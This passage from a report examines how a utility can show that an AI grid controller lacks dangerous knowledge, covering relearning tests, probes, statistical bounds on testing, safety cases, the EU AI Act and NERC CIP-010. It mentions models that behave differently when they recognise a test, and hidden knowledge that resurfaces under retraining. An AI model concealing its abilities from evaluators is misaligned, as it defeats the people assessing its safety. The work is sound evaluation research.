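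Records of filtered text are weaker evidence. Suppose one token in a million in a 500-billion-token collection is about attacking relays, and a filter removes 99 percent of that text (both figures are invented). About 5,000 tokens remain, or roughly ten pages. The model may learn nothing from so little text scattered through such a large collection, so the filter's misses don't show that the model has the knowledge. But the utility can no longer rely on the record alone to show that the knowledge is absent.

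Even a complete record doesn't settle what a model has inferred, such as when people are at home.

### Question sets

A test score can overstate or understate what a model knows. On the original biology test in *Deep Ignorance*, a model could beat chance without knowing any biology by choosing the longest answer.

The more dangerous mistake is to treat a low score as proof that the knowledge is absent. Lee, Foote and colleagues suppressed multiplication and division in a model, which then failed nearly every such problem. A utility might well have concluded that the skills were gone, but the model relearned both much faster than a student model distilled from it did.

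Guessing also blurs the results. If a model knows a share $k$ of the answers and picks at random among four options for the rest, its expected score $s$ is

$$s = k + \frac{1-k}{4}$$

If a model guesses whenever it doesn't know the answer, a score of 28 percent on a four-option multiple-choice test corresponds to knowing 4 percent of the answers. With 1,000 questions, chance moves the score by about 1.4 percentage points either way, so even a model that scores exactly 25 percent could know about 3 percent of the answers. Written answers avoid this problem, but someone has to grade them.

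### What 3,000 clean answers establish

Suppose the testers ask $n$ independent questions, and each has the same probability $p$ of drawing out excluded knowledge. The probability that none does so is $(1-p)^n$. The 95 percent upper bound is the value of $p$ at which a clean result would have only a 5 percent chance:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1-0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

| Questions | Failures | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
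|---|---|---|
| 300 | 0 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0 | 0.10% |
| 3,000 | 1 | 0.16% |
| 30,000 | 0 | 0.010% |

A bound of 0.1 percent sounds low, but a system that handles 1,000 requests a day could still fail about once a day.

The bound also rises if the questions aren't independent. If the 3,000 questions are 300 facts in ten wordings each, and the model responds to all ten wordings of a fact in the same way, the test is equivalent to 300 independent questions and the bound is 1 percent. If the 3,000 questions are independent but the graders miss half of all failures, a clean result supports a bound of 0.2 percent.

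The most important condition is that future questions come from the same source as the test questions. This may be roughly true of ordinary requests from operators, but not of those from an attacker, who searches for wording that works. If one wording in 100,000 gets the model to reveal excluded knowledge, a test with 3,000 random wordings has only a 3 percent chance of finding one. An attacker can keep trying and use each answer to improve the next attempt.

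Random samples also missed the worst line-switching decisions that Chevalier and colleagues found with an optimiser. Random sampling can easily miss rare bad cases, even in networks like these, where nothing was concealed.

### Drawing out hidden ability

When a model scores low on a set of questions, testers can reword the request, supply examples, give the model tools and more time, or train it briefly on the task. If the ability then appears, the low score was misleading.

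Tools alone can greatly affect a model's performance, as a solver did for the language models that Tripathi and colleagues tested on power-flow questions. Nobody was trying to exclude that knowledge, but if a utility tests a restricted model without tools and then connects it to some, the result is weak evidence about the system in use. Documents can also supply excluded knowledge. The filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* could answer questions on the excluded biology when given a passage to read.

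Some models also behave differently when they recognise a test, so testers need methods that don't depend on the model's cooperation, mainly training. According to Clymer and colleagues, the best current method is supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model on worked examples of the task. If the model still fails, they consider it strong evidence that the model can't do the task, at least by the strategies in the examples. Failure after reinforcement learning is weaker evidence, because trial and error may never find a solution that the model is capable of.

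If fine-tuning succeeds, the model may already have had the ability, or the examples may have taught it. Testers can tell which only by comparing the model with one that started without the ability, as a relearning test does.

### Probes of internal signals

A probe is a small program trained to predict a given fact from a network's internal signals. For the demand forecaster, testers could record its internal signals on many evenings, label each evening with the number of occupied homes, and train the probe to predict that number from the signals.

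Probes can find knowledge that tests of a controller's output miss. In the two-input controller, for example, a probe for the most dangerous line would probably detect the extra neurons that never affect the controller's commands.

A successful probe needs to be compared with an equally simple probe of the raw inputs. Suppose the first predicts occupancy correctly 85 percent of the time from the network's signals, and the second does so 84 percent of the time from the raw load data (invented figures). The information was already in the inputs, and the network has hardly made it easier to read. If the second figure were 60 percent, the network itself would have derived information about households from the load data.

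If a probe doesn't find a fact, that is weak evidence that the network lacks it. The network may store the fact in a form the probe is too simple to read, or in a layer nobody checked. The pruning experiments by Michaud and colleagues also suggest that knowledge isn't neatly stored in one place. Testers can look only for facts they have thought of and have labelled examples for. There seem to be no published error rates for probes on infrastructure controllers.

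### Relearning tests

The best behavioural evidence comes from comparing the restricted model with a reference model that never saw the excluded material. The two should have the same size, the same architecture and otherwise the same training. Testers train isolated copies of both on the excluded material, in the same order, and measure how many steps each needs to reach a chosen score. The head start is the ratio

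$$S = \frac{T_{\text{reference}}}{T_{\text{restricted}}}$$

where $T$ is the number of steps. If $S$ is close to 1, the restricted model learns like a beginner. The scores below are invented.

| Steps of training on the material | Reference model | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| 100 | 26% | 26% | 38% |
| 300 | 30% | 29% | 50% |
| 2,000 | 50% | 50% | 58% |

All three models start at chance level, so a question set can't distinguish them. Model A needs as many steps as the reference model to reach 50 percent, so $S$ is 1. Model B reaches 50 percent in 300 steps, so $S$ is about 6.7, and the utility should conclude that Model B's builders hid the knowledge without removing it.

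Equal learning speed is stronger evidence that the knowledge is absent than a low score is, because it depends on the model's parameters as well as its answers. A small change can stop a model from giving an answer while leaving almost everything that produced the answer in place. Further training then only has to undo that change, which is faster than learning the material for the first time. The bilingual model's quick relearning of Korean shows that this happens in practice.

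If the testers run each model five times and the number of steps varies by about 150 from run to run, the true averages could differ by up to about 220 steps even when the measured averages are equal. With a reference time of 2,000 steps, the comparison could therefore miss a head start of around 10 percent.

Slow learning doesn't necessarily mean the model lacked the excluded knowledge either, because some removal methods aim to make retraining difficult and others damage the whole model. Testers can check for this by also training both models on a harmless subject that is new to both. If the restricted model learns that subject unusually slowly too, its slow progress on the excluded material is weak evidence that the knowledge was absent.

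A single dangerous fact could also go unnoticed, because it would hardly change the average speed. One remedy is to divide the excluded facts into two unrelated halves, train the model on the first and test it only on the second. For example, a model shouldn't learn about one manufacturer's relays from facts about another's. If the model's score on the second half rises well above the reference model's, it must already have contained those facts.

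The biggest practical problem is obtaining a reference model for comparison. A utility that buys a general model usually has no otherwise identical model that never saw the excluded material, and training one would be very expensive. Lee, Foote and colleagues could make the comparison because their models were small.

A relearning test on malware doesn't make sense for a controller that receives only line loads and weather, because such a network can't take in text. The evidence that it lacks malware knowledge has to come from its training record and narrow inputs. A relearning test would still work for household routines, since engineers can train the network to predict occupancy and compare its progress with that of a newly initialized network.

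### A safety case for the line controller

A safety case needs arguments as well as claims and evidence. Lee and colleagues describe arguments as the rules that connect the evidence to the claims. A test report therefore doesn't support a claim until someone has explained why the test is relevant.

Consider a small neural controller that relieves overloaded lines. It receives line loads, generation, substation totals and forecasts. It can open and close couplers in nine substations and change the output of six power plants, and a safety filter checks every command. The utility makes two claims about it:

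1. **Knowledge-limited:** the controller has no usable knowledge of how to attack software or persuade people.
2. **Actuation-limited:** the controller can send only permitted commands to those fifteen sites, and none of them leaves the grid overloaded or insecure.

The table breaks these claims into seven links. The first three support the first claim, and the last four support the second. The last three columns show what happens to each link if the utility retrains the controller in a software update, adds a sensor whose readings go to both the controller and the filter, or adds a language assistant that reads work orders and tells the controller which lines are available.

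| Link | Rests on | Software update | New sensor | Language assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The training record is complete | Test: a second copy has identical parameters | Redo | Redo | Redo |
| 2. Nothing in the record teaches the excluded knowledge | Assumption | Review | Review | Review |
| 3. The controller receives only the listed measurements and forecasts | Test: engineers trace every connection | Redo | Redo | Fails |
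| 4. Its commands can reach only the fifteen sites | Test: engineers try to reach others | Redo | Redo | Redo |
| 5. No generation command exceeds 12 megawatts for any permitted input | Proof | Redo | Redo | Redo |
| 6. The filter releases only commands that keep the modelled grid within N-1 | Proof | Holds if the filter is unchanged | Redo | Holds if the filter is unchanged |
| 7. The grid model and the measurements match the real grid | Assumption, with regular checks | Holds | Review | Review |

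Both proofs support the actuation claim, but the knowledge claim rests on tests and an assumption. The assumption is reasonable for software attacks, because power flows don't describe a relay's code, but less reasonable for persuasion if the controller learns from operators' reactions.

The language assistant weakens the case most. The controller may have learned nothing new, but a general model now writes some of its inputs, so the utility can no longer treat the controller as isolated from outside knowledge. Clymer and colleagues address this kind of problem in a separate step, where developers who have assessed each part of a system alone must then look for harm that the parts could cause together.

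They also suggest attaching a probability to each link. If link $i$ is wrong with probability $q_i$, the probability that at least one link is wrong is at most

$$q_1+q_2+\dots+q_7$$

If each has a 1 percent chance of being wrong, the whole case has up to a 7 percent chance of being wrong. However, not every error leads to every harm. A blackout requires only the actuation claim to fail. To attack a computer outside the grid, the controller would need both the knowledge and a way to reach that computer. The knowledge claim has at most a 3 percent chance of failing and link 4 has a 1 percent chance, so the chance that both fail is at most 0.03 percent if the failures are independent. They may not be, because a single carelessly made internet connection would break links 3 and 4 together.

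Clymer and colleagues recommend that regulators read a "risk case", which argues that the system is dangerous, alongside the safety case. The risk case seems especially useful for link 2, because the people who chose the training data are poorly placed to notice what else a model might learn from it.

If the controller were a language model from an outside supplier, the case could become invalid without the utility noticing. Lee and colleagues point out that suppliers may update such models without telling the system's owner, which undermines the assumption that the certified configuration stays fixed.

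### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on "high-risk" AI. This category includes AI systems used as safety components in managing and operating road traffic or the supply of electricity, gas, heating or water. Railway systems can become high-risk through separate rules for regulated products. McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026) reports that the Commission's draft guidelines add the condition that a government must have designated the organisation using the system as a "critical entity". The same controller could therefore be high-risk at one utility and not at another.

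Volkova, Anapyanova and colleagues (2024) object in *Being Accountable is Smart* that the term "safety component" may miss the most important grid functions. They base this on recital 55, part of the Act's explanatory introduction, which describes safety components of infrastructure as protecting the system but "not necessary in order for the system to function". A fire alarm fits that description, but voltage and frequency control don't, because a grid can't run without them. A supplier could therefore argue that AI for voltage control isn't a safety component because it's indispensable.

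The EU has since amended the Act through the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Parliament and Council of the European Union, 2026). A component qualifies if it is intended to prevent or reduce risks to the health and safety of people or property, or if its failure would endanger them. Systems used solely for purposes such as performance optimisation or convenience, with no bearing on safety, don't count. But under the amended Article 6, a system whose failure would endanger health and safety counts despite that exception.

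This answers much of the objection. If a faulty voltage controller can black out a city, its failure endangers people, whether or not the grid needs it to function. Some doubt remains about how direct the danger has to be. The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* guidance gives examples on both sides of the line, and none of them involves voltage or frequency control:

| AI system | High-risk? | Reason or condition |
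|---|---|---|
| Detects anomalies to support decisions on load distribution, grid stability or shutdowns | Yes | It supports critical functions |
| Warns the control room of a coming outage | No | It's one precaution among several and doesn't act by itself |
| Forecasts grid imbalances under human supervision | No | It has no direct link to potential harm, although errors can affect grid stability |
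| Monitors road traffic and adjusts traffic lights | Yes | It has a direct effect on safety |

The first two are hard to tell apart because both find warning signs and leave the decision to a person. The traffic example is closest to the line controller because both act on what they measure. By that comparison, a controller that switches lines by itself probably counts as high-risk, and a tool that only lists options, such as TenneT's, probably doesn't.

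A utility could still argue that its relays and safety filter provide the protection, since the Commission excludes a gas-pipeline tool partly because separate safety systems keep working without it. That argument is weaker for a controller whose commands can cause the emergency. The Commission's guidelines were still a draft in July 2026, and they will not be binding even once adopted, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the law authoritatively.

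The duties for these systems now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. The European Parliament and the Council of the European Union attribute the delay to late technical standards and unready national authorities. If a supplier lawfully sells at least one unit of a controller before the new date, it can keep selling that model without meeting the new requirements until it significantly changes the design, at which point all the duties apply. This gives suppliers a reason to avoid major updates, including ones that would make a controller safer. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

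The duties include risk management, suitable training data, technical documentation, automatic logs, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity. None requires a supplier to show that a model lacks particular knowledge. The data must be relevant to the system's purpose, which favours grid data, but also representative, which can favour broader data. The documentation must cover where the training data came from. A utility could use those records for links 1 and 2 of its safety case, although the law doesn't require that argument.

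The Omnibus comes nearest to regulating what a model is capable of in a new ban, unrelated to infrastructure, on systems that produce child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. A general image model falls under the ban if such output is foreseeable and reproducible and the supplier lacks adequate safeguards. Possible safeguards include cleaning the training data, but also training the model to refuse and filtering its output, so even this ban lets suppliers suppress a capability instead of ensuring it is absent.

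### CIP-010 and changes after approval

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) sets mandatory cybersecurity standards for the high-voltage grid in the United States and much of Canada. The standard most relevant to keeping a safety case up to date is CIP-010, which covers configuration changes and vulnerability assessments. The details here are from version 4, which would be replaced by NERC's *CIP-010-5* (2024), now a final draft.

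Version 4 requires utilities to record a baseline configuration for their more important control systems. The baseline has five parts:

- the operating system or firmware
- commercial and open-source software
- custom software
- network ports that other devices can reach
- installed security patches

The utility must authorise and document any change from the baseline, and update the baseline within 30 days. It must also check that the change hasn't weakened the required security controls. For the systems with the highest potential impact, it must test changes beforehand where feasible and check for unauthorised changes at least every 35 days.

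A new version of the line controller's software would normally trigger these steps. But the list doesn't mention training data, model parameters, prompts or the measurements that a model receives. Ampyx Cyber's *AI Change Management for Utilities* (2026) warns that a supplier's model update can alter an AI tool's behaviour without changing the baseline. It also describes suppliers switching on new features in products approved years earlier, and employees connecting approved tools to new data. Ampyx Cyber is a consultancy that sells services in this area, but its warning is consistent with the five items. If the model runs on the supplier's computers, it can change without any change to the utility's own machines.

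CIP-010 is meant to catch unauthorised changes that could make equipment vulnerable. It doesn't require proof that a model lacks particular knowledge, so a utility could follow every step and still install a model with extensive knowledge of hacking.

A 2024 California bill on advanced AI came closer. As Clymer and colleagues describe it, the bill would have required developers to make a "positive safety determination" that "excludes hazardous capabilities". Developers would have needed evidence that a model lacked those capabilities, though the bill concerned advanced general models and not infrastructure controllers. The governor vetoed it in September 2024.

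A utility could close the gap in its own change control without a new law by adding four entries to the baseline for each AI controller: a digital fingerprint of the model's parameters, the version of the training record, the list of inputs, and the list of connected tools. A change to any of them would trigger a review of the corresponding links in the safety case. If the model runs on a supplier's computers, the utility can't take the fingerprint itself, so it would need a contract that fixes the model version and requires notice of any change.
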